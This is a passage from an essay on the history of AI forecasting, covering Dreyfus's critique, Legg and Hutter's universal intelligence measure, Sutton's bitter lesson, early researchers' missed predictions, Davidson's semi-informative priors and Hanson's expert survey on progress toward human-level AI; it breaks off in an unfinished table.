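Dreyfus felt vindicated, but chess turned out to be a poor example for him. Greenblatt's program beat him the same year, and thirty years later IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion. Researchers did get from bad chess to excellent chess, though it took a long time. People were wrong to expect the same progress to continue into general intelligence, since Deep Blue could only play chess. Bar-Hillel's warning therefore covers two inferences that should be judged separately. Expecting a program that does a task badly to lead to one that does it well has often proved right, given a few decades, but expecting success at one task to lead to success at everything mostly has not.

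Dreyfus concentrated on the inference from one task to everything. He compared AI researchers to a man who climbs a tree to reach the moon and resents anyone who shouts at him to come down. The man gets nearer with every branch, and he would do better to start on fire and the wheel. In Dreyfus's view, the early programs succeeded because they avoided three things that people do all the time:

- taking account of cues at the fringe of attention without examining each one;
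- telling what is essential in a problem from what is accidental;
- tolerating ambiguity, by making a meaning only as precise as the situation requires. "Stay near me" means one thing to a child in a crowd and another to an astronaut on the moon.

He concluded that intelligent activities fall into four distinct areas rather than along a continuum, and that success in one area is no reason to expect success in another. He also thought that the limit Armer had mentioned was near.

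| Kind of activity | Examples | Dreyfus's verdict in 1965 | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association without meaning | Word-by-word translation, simple memory games | Within reach | Computers could already do it |
| Simple formal tasks | Noughts and crosses, draughts | Within reach | Programs were already good and became unbeatable |
| Complex formal tasks | Chess, Go, harder mathematics | Within reach only to a small extent | Programs beat the world chess champion in 1997 and one of the best Go players in 2016 |
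| Informal tasks | Riddles, translation in context, recognising distorted patterns | Out of reach of digital computers | Neural networks do all of these on digital computers |

This described the programs of 1965, and probably those of the next twenty years, better than most of what the researchers themselves were saying, but it was wrong about what digital computers can ever do.

*Why AI Is Harder Than We Think*, a 2021 paper by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, updated the first-step fallacy. The first of the four fallacies it describes is the belief that narrow intelligence lies on a continuum with general intelligence. Mitchell's examples include Deep Blue, IBM's quiz program Watson and the language model GPT-3, each of which people had called a step towards much more general intelligence. The other three fallacies help to explain why such steps look bigger than they are. People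 assume that what is easy for them is easy for a machine, although walking across a crowded room has proved harder to automate than calculus. They describe programs with words like "understand" and "learn", then take the words literally. And they suppose that intelligence is all in the brain, so a machine could have it without a body or emotions.

### Components that do not combine

Researchers could make excellent progress on every component of intelligence and still not have an intelligent machine, because the components also have to work together. Nicholas Cassimatis called this the integration problem in *Artificial Intelligence and Cognitive Science have the Same Problem*. A person following a conversation uses logic, memories of similar cases and a sense of what is probable, all within a fraction of a second. The best models of these three kinds of reasoning used such different methods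 that nobody knew how to combine them.

Cassimatis complained that his colleagues could do fantastic work by the standards of their field without coming any closer to human-level intelligence, because no standard required them to. A researcher could build a career on a slightly more accurate program for labelling parts of speech. He compared this with a science of birds that rewards accurate predictions of how fast wings flap. By that standard, the Wright brothers' plane would have been a failure, since its wings did not flap. *The Manifest Destiny of Artificial Intelligence*, written for American Scientist about fifty years after Minsky announced an era of problem-solving machines, similarly complained that the field had produced many clever gadgets, but that it was not at all clear they added up to a thinking machine.

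If McCarthy was right that fundamental new ideas were needed, more work of the existing kind would have produced only better gadgets. But neither he nor Cassimatis could say what the missing idea was or how anyone would recognise it beforehand, so their position was about as hard to test as the one they were criticising.

### A theory of intelligence at every level

*Universal Intelligence* (2007), by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, sets out a general theory of intelligence that covers levels far above the human. It builds on Solomonoff's earlier work on prediction. The paper defines intelligence informally as an agent's ability to do well in a wide range of environments, then expresses each part of that definition mathematically.

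An agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, a number between 0 and 1, and the agent replies with an action. In Legg and Hutter's example, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two 50-cent coins land, and keeps both coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, guessing one head wins half the time, and guessing none or two wins a quarter of the time each. An intelligent player starts by guessing one, and changes the guess if the results suggest the coins are biased.

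The agent's success in an environment is the total reward it can expect over all time. Legg and Hutter consider only environments where the total reward never exceeds 1, rather than discounting distant rewards as economists usually would. An agent that discounts each step by 5% effectively looks only about 20 steps ahead, and some tasks require more foresight than that.

Because there are infinitely many environments, one cannot average over them with equal weights. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight, citing Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation consistent with the data. For example, when intelligence testers ask what comes after 2, 4, 6, 8, nearly everyone says 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces 2, 4, 6, 8, but then gives 58. Testers mark 58 wrong even though it is consistent with the data.

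To measure simplicity, they use Kolmogorov complexity, written K, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a thing. A string of a trillion zeros is very long but has low complexity, because a very short program can print it. The intelligence of an agent π (pi) is then

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over every computable environment μ (mu), and V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment. In words: for each environment, multiply the agent's expected reward by a weight that halves with every extra bit of complexity, then add up the results.

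This favours generality. Suppose there are three environments with complexities of 2, 3 and 5 bits, so that their weights are 1/4, 1/8 and 1/32. A specialist that earns the full reward of 1 in the most complex environment and nothing elsewhere scores about 0.03. A generalist that earns only 0.4 in each scores about 0.16. Legg and Hutter mention that if the rules of chess changed, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until engineers reworked it.

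Nobody can compute Υ exactly. To be sure of having the shortest program, one would have to check all the shorter ones, and some of those run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell which ones. Υ also depends on the programming language used to measure length, so two people who choose different languages may rank the same agents differently. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, acknowledge that turning the definition into a practical test is not straightforward. They built a prototype and used it to score several simple artificial agents. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions across many environments but rejects using Occam's razor to weight them. Where data are missing, someone has to choose which possibilities to take seriously, and preferring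 short programs is one of several ways to choose.

Even a computable version of Legg and Hutter's measure would not show how to build an intelligent agent, because they specify what the agent receives and sends but deliberately leave open what goes on inside it. Hutter had also described an ideal agent, AIXI, that chooses the best action by weighing every computable explanation of what it has seen, but no computer can run it.

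The theory puts a chess program, a person and a superintelligence on one scale, but this doesn't refute Dreyfus and Mitchell. Measuring two systems on the same scale doesn't show that improving the lower one step by step will eventually produce the higher one. The heights of a treetop and the moon can both be measured in metres, and a man who climbs a tree does gain height, but he can't reach the moon that way.

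### Human level as an arbitrary point

No value of Υ marks human level, which is an arbitrary point on such a scale because human abilities are those that happened to help one species of primate survive and reproduce. There is no obvious reason for progress in machines to slow at that level, just as progress in cars did not slow when they became as fast as horses.

If nothing special happens at human level, small steps that lead to it would also lead past it, which is more than defenders of the incremental argument usually intend to show. Researchers would not need a distinct theory to get just above human level, and machines could be roughly equal to people for only a short time.

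Whether human level is an arbitrary threshold depends on how a machine learns. It is an important limit for a machine that only imitates people, because the machine has nobody better than the best human to imitate. Go programs got past this limit by playing against themselves, with the rules of the game determining who won. Researchers can do the same in mathematics when a computer can check the proofs. It is much less clear how to do this for advice about marriage or foreign policy, where people disagree about the right answer and may not learn who was wrong until years later.

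### Sutton's case for general methods

Go is one of the cases Rich Sutton (2019) uses in *The Bitter Lesson*, the best-known argument about which kind of small step works. He argues that the most effective methods over seventy years have been general ones that can use more and more computing power. Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, thinks his colleagues have been slow to accept this.

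He describes the same pattern in four fields. Chess researchers tried to program a human understanding of the game, and when a machine that relied on massive search beat the world champion, they complained that brute force was not how people play. Go researchers put enormous effort into avoiding search, but about twenty years after the chess result, programs that combined search with learning from self-play overtook theirs. In a speech-recognition contest in the 1970s, entrants who used knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract lost to entrants who used statistical methods and far more computation. Computer vision researchers designed detectors for edges and other features by hand, then abandoned them when deep neural networks did better.

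Sutton explains this by the falling cost of computing. A researcher who assumes computing power will stay fixed can only get ahead by adding human knowledge. This always helps in the short run and is personally satisfying, but the gains level off. Over slightly more time than a typical research project takes, computing gets much cheaper, and a simpler method overtakes the carefully designed one. In the earlier arithmetic, the gains from hand-built knowledge keep halving, while search and learning keep producing gains for as long as computing power grows.

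Sutton partly supports the incremental argument. He agrees that nobody needs a theory of what minds contain, because he thinks the contents are irredeemably complex and that machines should discover them themselves. But he rejects copying how people think, one ability after another. On his account, many of the small steps of the first fifty years followed an approach whose progress levels off, however good each step was.

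Sutton's evidence has limits. Chess and speech transcription have clear scores, which makes learning and search much easier to apply to them than to tasks where nobody can say what counts as success. In *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, the economist Brad DeLong (2025) accepts that computing plus general methods keeps winning but asks which problems they can solve. Sutton also picked his cases in hindsight, and he acknowledges that vision networks still use convolution, a human-designed method that applies one small pattern detector across a whole image.

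### What language models have changed

OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, could attempt a translation, a summary or a short program when a user described the task in ordinary words, but it did many of these tasks badly. This is the situation Bar-Hillel warned about. Six years later, its successors do them well. Of Mitchell's examples, GPT-3 was a step towards something much more general, while Deep Blue and Watson were not.

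An early success doesn't show that a method will lead to human-level intelligence. People took Newell and Simon's problem-solver, expert systems and Cyc for first steps toward it, and anyone who believed every such announcement would have been wrong far more often than right. A better guide is whether the system can also do tasks it wasn't built for, and whether the same method keeps improving with more data and computing. Expert systems failed both tests. GPT-3 passed the first, and it was a larger version of a weaker model, so by 2020 the evidence went beyond a promising demonstration.

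The third premise of the incremental argument has held up well, since digital computers have proved capable of things critics thought they could not do, above all using language in context. The second has held up less well, because researchers spent decades on separate programs for parsing, translation, summarising and answering questions, and then a single network trained to predict text learned to do all of them. Nobody had to solve the integration problem by joining a logical module to a probabilistic one. Cassimatis had imagined a program that could discuss a person's schedule as well as a human assistant could, and said it would very likely contain powerful new ideas about how the mind combines information. Such programs are now ordinary products, but if they contain those ideas, people have mostly not yet managed to extract them from the networks.

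Dreyfus was right that rules and explicit facts would not be enough. He quoted Shannon's suggestion that language and pattern recognition might require a computer that works with "patterns, concepts, and vague similarities", which is a fair description of a neural network. But he wrongly thought this meant abandoning the digital computer. Programmers could simulate such a machine on one, so researchers reached neural networks by changing their approach while keeping much the same technology.

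Language models also fit Sutton's lesson less neatly than people often say. They use a general learning method and an enormous amount of computing, but they learn first from text that people wrote, so they take in more human knowledge than any team of engineers could have entered by hand. This fits the old defence of the incremental argument, that machines can learn from human beings, better than it fits the idea of a program that discovers everything for itself.

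Those who had called for new ideas can reply that scaling succeeded only because researchers found them. The transformer, a network design from 2017 that lets each word in a passage draw directly on the others, made it practical to train on very large amounts of text. Researchers later used people's ratings to make models follow instructions, and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers to improve their reasoning. Nobody has trained a 1990 network design with 2026 computing power, but it would almost certainly do much worse than today's models.

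This reply is sound, but anyone who makes it grants much of the incremental argument. The transformer's inventors were trying to improve machine translation, one of the component tasks that critics regarded as a distraction, and their design turned out to be useful for nearly everything, though it was not a theory of common sense. If ideas of this size count as the missing ones, ordinary research can produce them, and the need for new ideas is then an objection to putting a date on the argument's conclusion rather than to the argument itself. Someone who accepted all three premises in 2006 could not have known whether the design would appear in eleven years or in sixty.

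## What missed predictions and other sciences show

Several founders of the field predicted when AI would reach certain milestones. By 2006 most of those dates had passed, and critics had spent decades quoting the forecasts as evidence that AI never delivers. Many critics quoted them second-hand. Some of the original forecasts are more careful than the versions in circulation, and one of the most famous was probably made up.

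### The forecasts in their original words

| Forecast | Due | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1950: a program fools 30% of questioners for five minutes | About 2000 | About 2025 |
| Simon, 1957: a computer is world chess champion | 1967 | 1997 |
| Good, 1959: a "really useful artificial brain" | 1972–1989 | Not by then |
| Simon, 1960: machines can do any human work | 1980 | Not yet, if physical work counts |
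| Minsky, 1967: machines can handle nearly every kind of thinking | About 1997, if a generation is 30 years | Arguably in the 2020s |

Turing (1950) made the most exact prediction. He expected that in about fifty years people could program a computer to play his imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have at most a 70% chance of identifying it correctly after five minutes. The machine would have to fool only 30% of interrogators. Brooks reports this as a 70% chance of fooling a person, which is a much higher bar.

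Turing also predicted that the computer would need about 10⁹ binary digits of memory, or 125 megabytes. An ordinary home computer had roughly that much in 2000, so the hardware was ready on time, but nobody had a good enough program to run on it. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* describes the experiment in which a program finally met his standard. Nearly 500 people took part, and each interrogator chatted with a person and a program at the same time. Interrogators picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when the researchers had told it to play a particular character, and 36% of the time when they hadn't. Both figures meet his standard. An earlier model might have met it too if given a good enough character to play, so the program came at most 25 years late.

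Interrogators also picked ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, 23% of the time. If a program that crude can get most of the way to Turing's 30% bar, the bar was a weaker test of intelligence than he probably supposed. His memory estimate was also far too low, at least for the models that passed. Meta's Llama 3.1, which interrogators picked 56% of the time when it played a character, has 405 billion adjustable numbers. At 16 binary digits each, they take up about 6,500 times the memory he estimated.

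Simon's chess forecast comes from a 1957 talk. Muehlhauser (2016), who read many early forecasts in context, reports that Simon also expected a computer to write music that critics would value within ten years. In the same talk, Simon predicted that a computer would prove an important new mathematical theorem. In 1996 a program settled the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem open since the 1930s. If that result counts as important, both the theorem and the chess champion took about four times as long as Simon had predicted.

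His better-known claim is that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do". People usually cite it from a 1965 book, but Muehlhauser dates it to 1960, which moves the deadline from 1985 to 1980. Muehlhauser also doubts that Simon meant human-level AI, because Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage over machines in many jobs. This defence is only partly convincing, because people can have a comparative advantage even in jobs that machines are able to do. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary still employs one, because her own hours are worth more in the operating theatre. Simon said plainly that machines would be able to do every job, and he was wrong about that. But his list of the jobs people would keep longest, which included manual work in rough surroundings and face-to-face service, has proved fairly accurate.

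Good's 1959 forecast had two parts, and critics tend to omit one of them. He guessed that an artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1½, if anyone built it in the next 100 years, which he thought more likely than not. The dates had failed by 1990, but the 100-year forecast runs until 2059 and looks likely to hold. Good also kept revising the date. In 1962 he guessed 1978, which was 16 years away. In 1970 he guessed 1994, give or take ten years, which was 24 years away, though by then he meant a machine far beyond any human.

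Minsky wrote in 1967 that within a generation "few compartments of intellect" would remain out of machines' reach. He had been more cautious in 1961, when, at 33, he said that machines "may" surpass people in general intelligence within his lifetime. They had not done so when he died in 2016, though he may prove to have been nearly right.

The quotation that has most damaged Minsky's reputation comes from a 1970 article in *Life* magazine, which quotes him as promising a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in "from three to eight years". Minsky vehemently denied saying it and wrote a long rebuttal. Bert Raphael, who worked on the robot described in the article, said that many of its quotations were imaginary or out of context and that the reporter had never seen the robot run. The article also misspells the robot's name and calls Turing "Ronald". The quotation is therefore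 very poor evidence of how optimistic people were about AI in 1970.

### How typical the optimism was

Muehlhauser concluded that hype about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that people now exaggerate how much hype there was even then. The great majority of early papers gave no opinion about how fast the field would move. Researchers who expected slow progress had less reason to publish a date, so the published forecasts were probably more optimistic than the field as a whole.

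Some prominent people were openly sceptical. At a 1961 panel, McCarthy told John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, that Pierce's general picture of computers was "almost completely false". Minsky offered to bet that the IBM 704, a 1954 computer, could eventually read handwriting faster than a person. Pierce answered, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?" Shannon, who had signed the Dartmouth proposal, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were a long way off, if they ever came.

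The best evidence about what ordinary researchers expected is a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI, which Michie (1973) reported in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*. Asked when computers would show intelligence at an adult human level, 27% said within 20 years, 32% said 20 to 50 years, and 42% said more than 50 years (figures are rounded). The last and largest group was right, since nobody had built such a machine by 1992 and few people would say anyone had by 2022.

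The poll is crude. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* notes that it seems to have offered no choice between 20 and 50 years, so someone who expected 35 years had to round up or down. But its respondents were clearly more cautious than Simon or Minsky. Michie himself thought there was no objective basis for predicting the rate of development and that he could only record samples of opinion.

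After about 1973, forecasts of human-level AI nearly stopped. People who later collected published predictions found only three made by individuals between 1971 and 1992, all extrapolations of computer power. The excitement of the 1980s was mostly about expert systems that companies could sell. Researchers themselves introduced the phrase "AI winter" in 1984, at a panel where Drew McDermott urged his colleagues not to let expectations run too high. So most of the broken promises that people held against the field in 2006 were remarks that about half a dozen people had made more than 35 years earlier.

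Muehlhauser says he might well have believed the optimists if he had spent less than 15 hours looking into the subject at the time and had talked mostly to them. With more than 40 hours, he thinks he would probably have ended up closer to the views of Shannon and Pierce.

### Always twenty years away

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) tested the common joke that human-level AI is always twenty years away. They used 257 predictions, dating back to 1950, that two researchers had gathered for the Singularity Institute, a group concerned with the risks of advanced AI. Ninety-five of the predictions gave a date, and Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, taking the midpoint when the forecaster had given a range.

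The joke turned out to be partly true. Of the 62 predictions that the paper attributes to experts, 21 put human-level AI between 16 and 25 years ahead, far more than in any other span of similar length. But the rest varied widely, and gaps of fifty years between forecasts were common. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the suspicion that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. They could estimate life expectancy for 55 forecasters, and only 12 of those chose a date within five years of their expected death, so the suspicion looks false.

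Two other well-known findings from the paper don't hold up. The first was that experts and non-experts made nearly identical predictions, which suggested that expertise was worthless for predicting AI. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced this result to a misread spreadsheet column, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed with her. The column recorded whether a prediction rested on expert authority or on another kind of argument, so Kurzweil, Good and Brooks each appeared in both groups. When Armstrong sorted the forecasters correctly, the groups differed. Among AI researchers, 27% chose a date 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 54% of people who worked specifically on general intelligence.

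The second finding was that 15 failed predictions looked just like the whole collection. AI Impacts explains why this doesn't show that current predictions are likely to fail too. Suppose that in 1980, 1990 and 2000, one person predicts AI in 10 years, another in 20 and another in 30. By the end of 2010, all three predictions from 1980 have failed, along with two from 1990 and one from 2000. Short predictions fail first, so the failures include three 10-year predictions but only one 30-year prediction, even though people's habits never changed. If failed predictions match the whole collection, the later forecasters must have behaved differently from the earlier ones.

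AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* contains 65 predictions after the removal of duplicates and dubious entries. Predictions made before and after 2000 put AI about equally far in the future, measured from when they were made. The exceptions are the six made before 1980, which all put AI unusually soon.

If people keep predicting that human-level AI is the same number of years away as the decades pass, they are probably not learning much from what happens in between. Armstrong and Sotala think this is to be expected, because experts get good at judgements they make repeatedly and can soon check, as weather forecasters do every day. Someone who predicted that AI would arrive in 1990 had to wait decades to find out they were wrong, and had no chance to try again.

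Still, repeating "twenty years" can be reasonable. Suppose AI had a fixed 3.4% chance of arriving each year. Until it arrived, it would always have an even chance of arriving within the next twenty years, so a forecaster could correctly repeat the same interval every year. But nobody knew the yearly chance, and each year without success is some reason to lower the estimate.

### Genetics, flight and fusion

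McCarthy preferred to compare AI with other sciences. He pointed out that genetics took about a century to get from Gregor Mendel's experiments on peas to the genetic code. Mendel published in 1866, and biologists finished deciphering the code in 1966. On the same schedule, starting in 1956, AI was halfway to human level in 2006 and would reach it in 2056.

McCarthy's comparison with genetics is reasonable, but the century he counts from Mendel to the genetic code includes 34 years in which almost nobody read Mendel. Biologists rediscovered his work in 1900 and worked out the code 66 years later. The same interval from the 1956 workshop would put human-level AI in 2022. The endpoint is also somewhat arbitrary, because McCarthy could choose it only once he knew that biologists had reached it. Mendel was not looking for a genetic code, whereas the founders of AI named their goal at the start.

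Powered flight had a clear goal from the beginning, but its starting date is just as disputable:

| Project | Start | Finish | Years | Same span from 1956 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetics | Mendel's paper, 1866 | Genetic code, 1966 | 100 | 2056 |
| Genetics | Rediscovery of Mendel, 1900 | Genetic code, 1966 | 66 | 2022 |
| Flight | George Cayley's fixed-wing design, 1799 | The Wright brothers, 1903 | 104 | 2060 |
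| Flight | Otto Lilienthal's gliders, 1891 | The Wright brothers, 1903 | 12 | 1968 |
| Fusion power | First public forecasts, 1955 | No power station yet | More than 70 | After 2026 |

In a comparison with aviation, AI's progress looks more reasonable if the history of flight starts with Cayley than if it starts with Lilienthal. People hoped the comparison would show whether the AI researchers of 1956 were more like Cayley, who had the right basic design but no suitable engine, or Lilienthal, who was already flying, but they would need to know that already to choose the right starting point.

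The history of flight also shows that repeated failures are a poor guide to how much work remains. Wilbur Wright later recalled telling his brother in 1901 that men would not fly for fifty years. In October 1903 the *New York Times* suggested that a working flying machine might take one million to ten million years to develop. The Wrights flew about ten weeks later, in December 1903.

Fusion is perhaps the closest match to AI, since research began in the same decade and has the same reputation for always being a few decades from success. In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that researchers would learn to control fusion within two decades. But fusion researchers had a theory of what they needed and a number to track, the energy released by the fuel divided by the energy used to heat it. A reactor in England reached 0.67 in 1997. In December 2022 a laboratory in California got 3.15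 megajoules out for 2.05 megajoules of laser light, a ratio of about 1.5, though the lasers drew around 300 megajoules from the grid. A critic of fusion could therefore see that the field was making progress even though the predicted dates were wrong. AI had no agreed measure of this kind in 2006.

AI looks unfairly hopeless beside projects such as the Moon landing, which took eight years from President Kennedy's announcement. Michie agreed that the Apollo guidance computer was a masterpiece, but pointed out that engineers could write routines in advance for every likely situation, because space is simple and the equations are known. He thought it would be much harder to build a machine that could go to the tobacconist and back, because somebody might have blocked the stairs or locked the front door.

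Armstrong and Sotala similarly distinguish "grind" from insight. People can estimate fairly well how long a large amount of known work will take, but, as McCarthy had said, they can't estimate how long a new idea will take. Armstrong and Sotala give the example of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, and ask how anyone could predict when somebody will solve it.

### Reasoning from fifty years of failure

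We can use the record of failure without picking a favourite comparison, or at least while making the choice explicit. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956. Each year this person hears how much work has gone into AI, and that nobody has yet built AGI, which Davidson defines as programs that can do virtually any mental task as well as any human, at no greater cost. Davidson asks how likely this person should think it is that AGI will arrive by a given year.

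Davidson starts with a rule that the French mathematician Laplace proposed for estimating the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow, if you know only that it has risen on each of the last n days. Laplace treated each day as a trial with a constant but unknown chance of success, and assumed beforehand that every possible chance was equally likely. The result is the same as adding two days to the record, one with a sunrise and one without, and taking the fraction of days with a sunrise. Applied to AI, the rule gives a 1/(n + 2) chance of success in the next year after n years of failure.

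In 2020, after 64 years without human-level AI, Laplace's rule of succession gives a 1/66 chance of achieving it in the next year and a 20% chance by 2036. But the rule also gives a 1/2 chance for the first year, which is absurd. Hardly anybody in 1956 thought human-level AI had an even chance of being built within a year.

So Davidson lets the first-year chance be smaller. Call it 1/m. It is as though the person had already watched m years and seen one success. Each year of failure adds one to the total, so after n failed years the chance for the next year is

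1/(m + n).

To find the chance of success within k more years, first work out the chance of failing in all of them:

(m + n − 1)/(m + n) × (m + n)/(m + n + 1) × … × (m + n + k − 2)/(m + n + k − 1).

Each top number after the first cancels the bottom number before it, which leaves (m + n − 1)/(m + n + k − 1). The chance of at least one success is therefore

k/(m + n + k − 1).

For someone in 2006 estimating the chance of AGI by 2056, n and k are both 50. With m = 300, the chance is 50/399, or about 12.5%. With m = 2, which is Laplace's rule, it is 50/101, or about 50%.

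| First-year chance | Chance by 2006, seen from 1956 | Chance by 2026, seen from 2006 | Chance by 2056, seen from 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 98% | 28% | 50% |
| 1/100 | 34% | 12% | 25% |
| 1/300 | 14% | 5% | 12.5% |
| 1/1000 | 5% | 2% | 4.5% |

How much the failures change a person's forecast depends almost entirely on what they believed beforehand. Somebody who started with a 1/300 annual chance of success gave the first fifty years a 14% chance and would give the next fifty 12.5%, so half a century of failure has barely changed their forecast. Somebody who started at 1/2 was 98% sure of success by 2006, so the same failures change their forecast a great deal.

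Fifty years of failure also count against the starting assumption. Suppose that in 1956 a person thought 1/2 and 1/300 were equally good guesses at the chance of success in the first year. Fifty years of failure had a 2% chance under the first guess and an 86% chance under the second, so by 2006 the person should give the first guess only about 2% of the weight. Their combined estimate of the chance of success by 2056 is then about 13%. Davidson's full model updates a larger set of starting assumptions in the same way, including, in his central case, a 10% chance that AGI is impossible.

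Davidson chose 1/300 by looking at groups of past technologies that AGI might belong to, such as ambitious but feasible things that a serious scientific field was trying to build, and asking how often people succeed at them. He favours a range from 1/1000 to 1/100 and says that it is a judgement. This estimate also affects the result more than any other input. The choice of comparison therefore still decides much of the answer, as it did with Mendel and the Wrights, but readers can now see how much.

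A reader's comment on *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, which explains the method, calls the method useless because nobody can identify a "first trial" or give it a sensible probability. Davidson replies, in effect, that the formula is a convenient way to spread one's confidence over how much work the job will take, and that research needn't literally be a series of coin tosses. This seems right, but it does little to resolve the commenter's doubt about 1/m.

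### Counting effort instead of years

A calendar year is an odd unit for counting attempts, since only a few dozen people worked on AI in 1957 and many thousands did by 2006. Suppose one trial is the average amount of work researchers did per year between 1956 and 2006. There are still 50 failures, but if researchers do four times as much work in the next fifty years as in the first fifty, those years contain 200 trials. With m = 300, the chance of success by 2056 rises from 12.5% to 200/549, or 36%.

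This probably gives later work too much credit, because researchers in a crowded field often duplicate one another. Davidson defines a trial as a fixed percentage increase in the total work so far, so going from 100,000 researcher-years to 200,000 counts the same as going from 1,000 to 2,000. If the total had doubled every ten years up to 2006 and every five years after that, the next fifty years would contain 100 trials and the chance would be 22%.

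His own estimates for 2036, made in 2021, change in the same way. Counting calendar years gives 4%, counting researcher-years gives 8%, and counting the computing power developers use for the largest systems gives 15%. He averaged these and other versions and settled on about 8%, with a plausible range from 1% to 18%. He meant this as a starting point for someone who knew nothing about what AI programs could do. What they can do in 2026 justifies a much higher number.

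Effort spent without success can also count against the field. Turing thought that 3,000 programmer-years would be enough. Suppose each block of 3,000 is one attempt, and the first had an even chance of success. The million person-years that Brooks estimates for the period up to 2018 then contain about 333 failed attempts, and the next has only a 1 in 335 chance. But a field of 50,000 people would make 167 attempts in a decade, and the chance that at least one would succeed is 167/501, or a third. Turing's estimate of the work can therefore be far too low while the goal is still fairly close.

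### What a missed date proves

A missed prediction can't by itself show that progress was slow, because whether a prediction misses its date depends on the forecast as much as on the progress. If Simon had predicted forty years for computer chess instead of ten, he would have been right, even though the programmers would have done the same work.

The forecasters who named early dates all expected human-level AI too soon, and when Good chose a later date, he allowed noticeably little extra time between the forecast and the date. They knew how to write clever programs but evidently not how many more they would need. By 2006 there was good reason to give less weight to another forecast of "about twenty years", though the earlier misses didn't prove it wrong. Kurzweil's forecast that year was for 25 years ahead, at the edge of Armstrong and Sotala's suspicious cluster, and it is one of the few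 that now look about right.

The record of missed predictions shows that human-level AI was too hard for a few talented people to build in ten or twenty years with the computers of the 1960s, as some of them believed they could. It is much weaker evidence about whether the job would take another twenty years or another two hundred. By 1901, for example, people had failed to achieve powered flight in the 102 years since Cayley's design. Even Laplace's generous rule would then have given a chance of only 2/105, or about 2%, of success by 1903, when the Wright brothers flew.

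Critics who concluded from the missed predictions that human-level AI must be centuries away also had little evidence for their timeline. A list of failures shows only that something doesn't work yet. It would have left out that the Wright brothers' gliders were staying up longer before 1903, and that fusion experiments were producing more energy relative to the energy put in before 2022.

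## Expert surveys on the distance covered and the date of arrival

Researchers who have spent decades in a field of AI should have some sense of how far it has come, even if they can't say when human-level AI will arrive. The economist Robin Hanson began asking them about this progress in 2012, in *AI Progress Estimate*. Hanson had worked on AI at Lockheed and NASA from 1985 to 1993, and he had just been to a conference on reasoning with probabilities. The demonstration that impressed him most was a program that wrote sentences about short videos. Human judges rated 27% of the sentences true and thought only 8% described an event that mattered in the video.

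### Hanson's survey

Hanson asked people who had spent about twenty years in a subfield how much of the distance from where it stood twenty years earlier to human level it had since covered. He also asked whether progress had sped up. He wanted them to judge the subfield as researchers had defined it at the start of that period, because anyone looking back can pick out areas that happened to go well.

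His own guess for probabilistic methods was 5–10%, with no noticeable acceleration, and the few veterans he asked at the conference roughly agreed. Over the next five years he asked about 15 people he met at talks and workshops. The table below follows the list in AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey*. The last column is 20 years divided by the share covered, which gives the length of the whole journey, minus the 20 years already spent.

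| Year | Researcher | Subfield | Share covered in 20 years | Pace | Years left at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Hanson and a few others | Probabilistic methods | 5–10% | Steady | 180–380 |
| 2012 | Melanie Mitchell | Reasoning by analogy | 5% | Steady | 380 |
| 2012 | Murray Shanahan | Knowledge representation | 10% | Steady | 180 |
| 2013 | Wendy Hall | Computer-assisted training | Under 1% | – | Over 1,980 |
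| 2013 | Claire Cardie | Language | 20% | – | 80 |
| 2013 | Boi Faltings | Constraint satisfaction | Already past human level | – | None |
| 2014 | Aaron Dollar | Robotic grasping | Under 1% | Faster | Over 1,980 |
| 2014 | Timothy Meese | Early human vision | 5% | Slower | 380 |
| 2015 | Francesca Rossi | Constraint reasoning | 10% | Slower | 180 |
| 2015 | Margaret Boden | None in particular | 5% | – | 380 |
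| 2015 | David Kelley | Analysis of large datasets | 5% | Faster | 380 |
| 2016 | Henry Kautz | Language | 10% | Faster | 180 |
| 2016 | Jeff Legault | Robotics | 5% | Faster | 380 |
| 2017 | Thore Husfeldt | Explanations people can understand | Under 0.5% | – | Over 3,980 |

At 5–10% of the distance every twenty years, reaching human-level AI takes 200 to 400 years in total. Hanson concluded that it was probably at least a century away at current rates of progress, "and maybe a great many centuries". AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* later gave a median of 372 years from 2020, or 2392. A 5% answer from 2012 produces the same figure, because 400 years minus the 20 already spent and the 8 between 2012 and 2020 leaves 372.

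Only the survey's first answers fit the common summary of slow progress with no acceleration. Of the nine respondents whose views on the pace AI Impacts could count, four thought progress was accelerating, three thought it was steady and two thought it was slowing. All four who saw acceleration answered in 2014 or later, and three of them said it had happened in the previous few years.

### Why the extrapolation failed

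Dividing twenty years by 5% assumes a constant rate, and the result depends heavily on that assumption. If the share covered instead doubles at a fixed interval, growing from 5% to 100%, a factor of 20, takes only log₂ 20 ≈ 4.3 more doublings.

| If the share covered | Years left in 2012 | Human level in |
|---|---|---|
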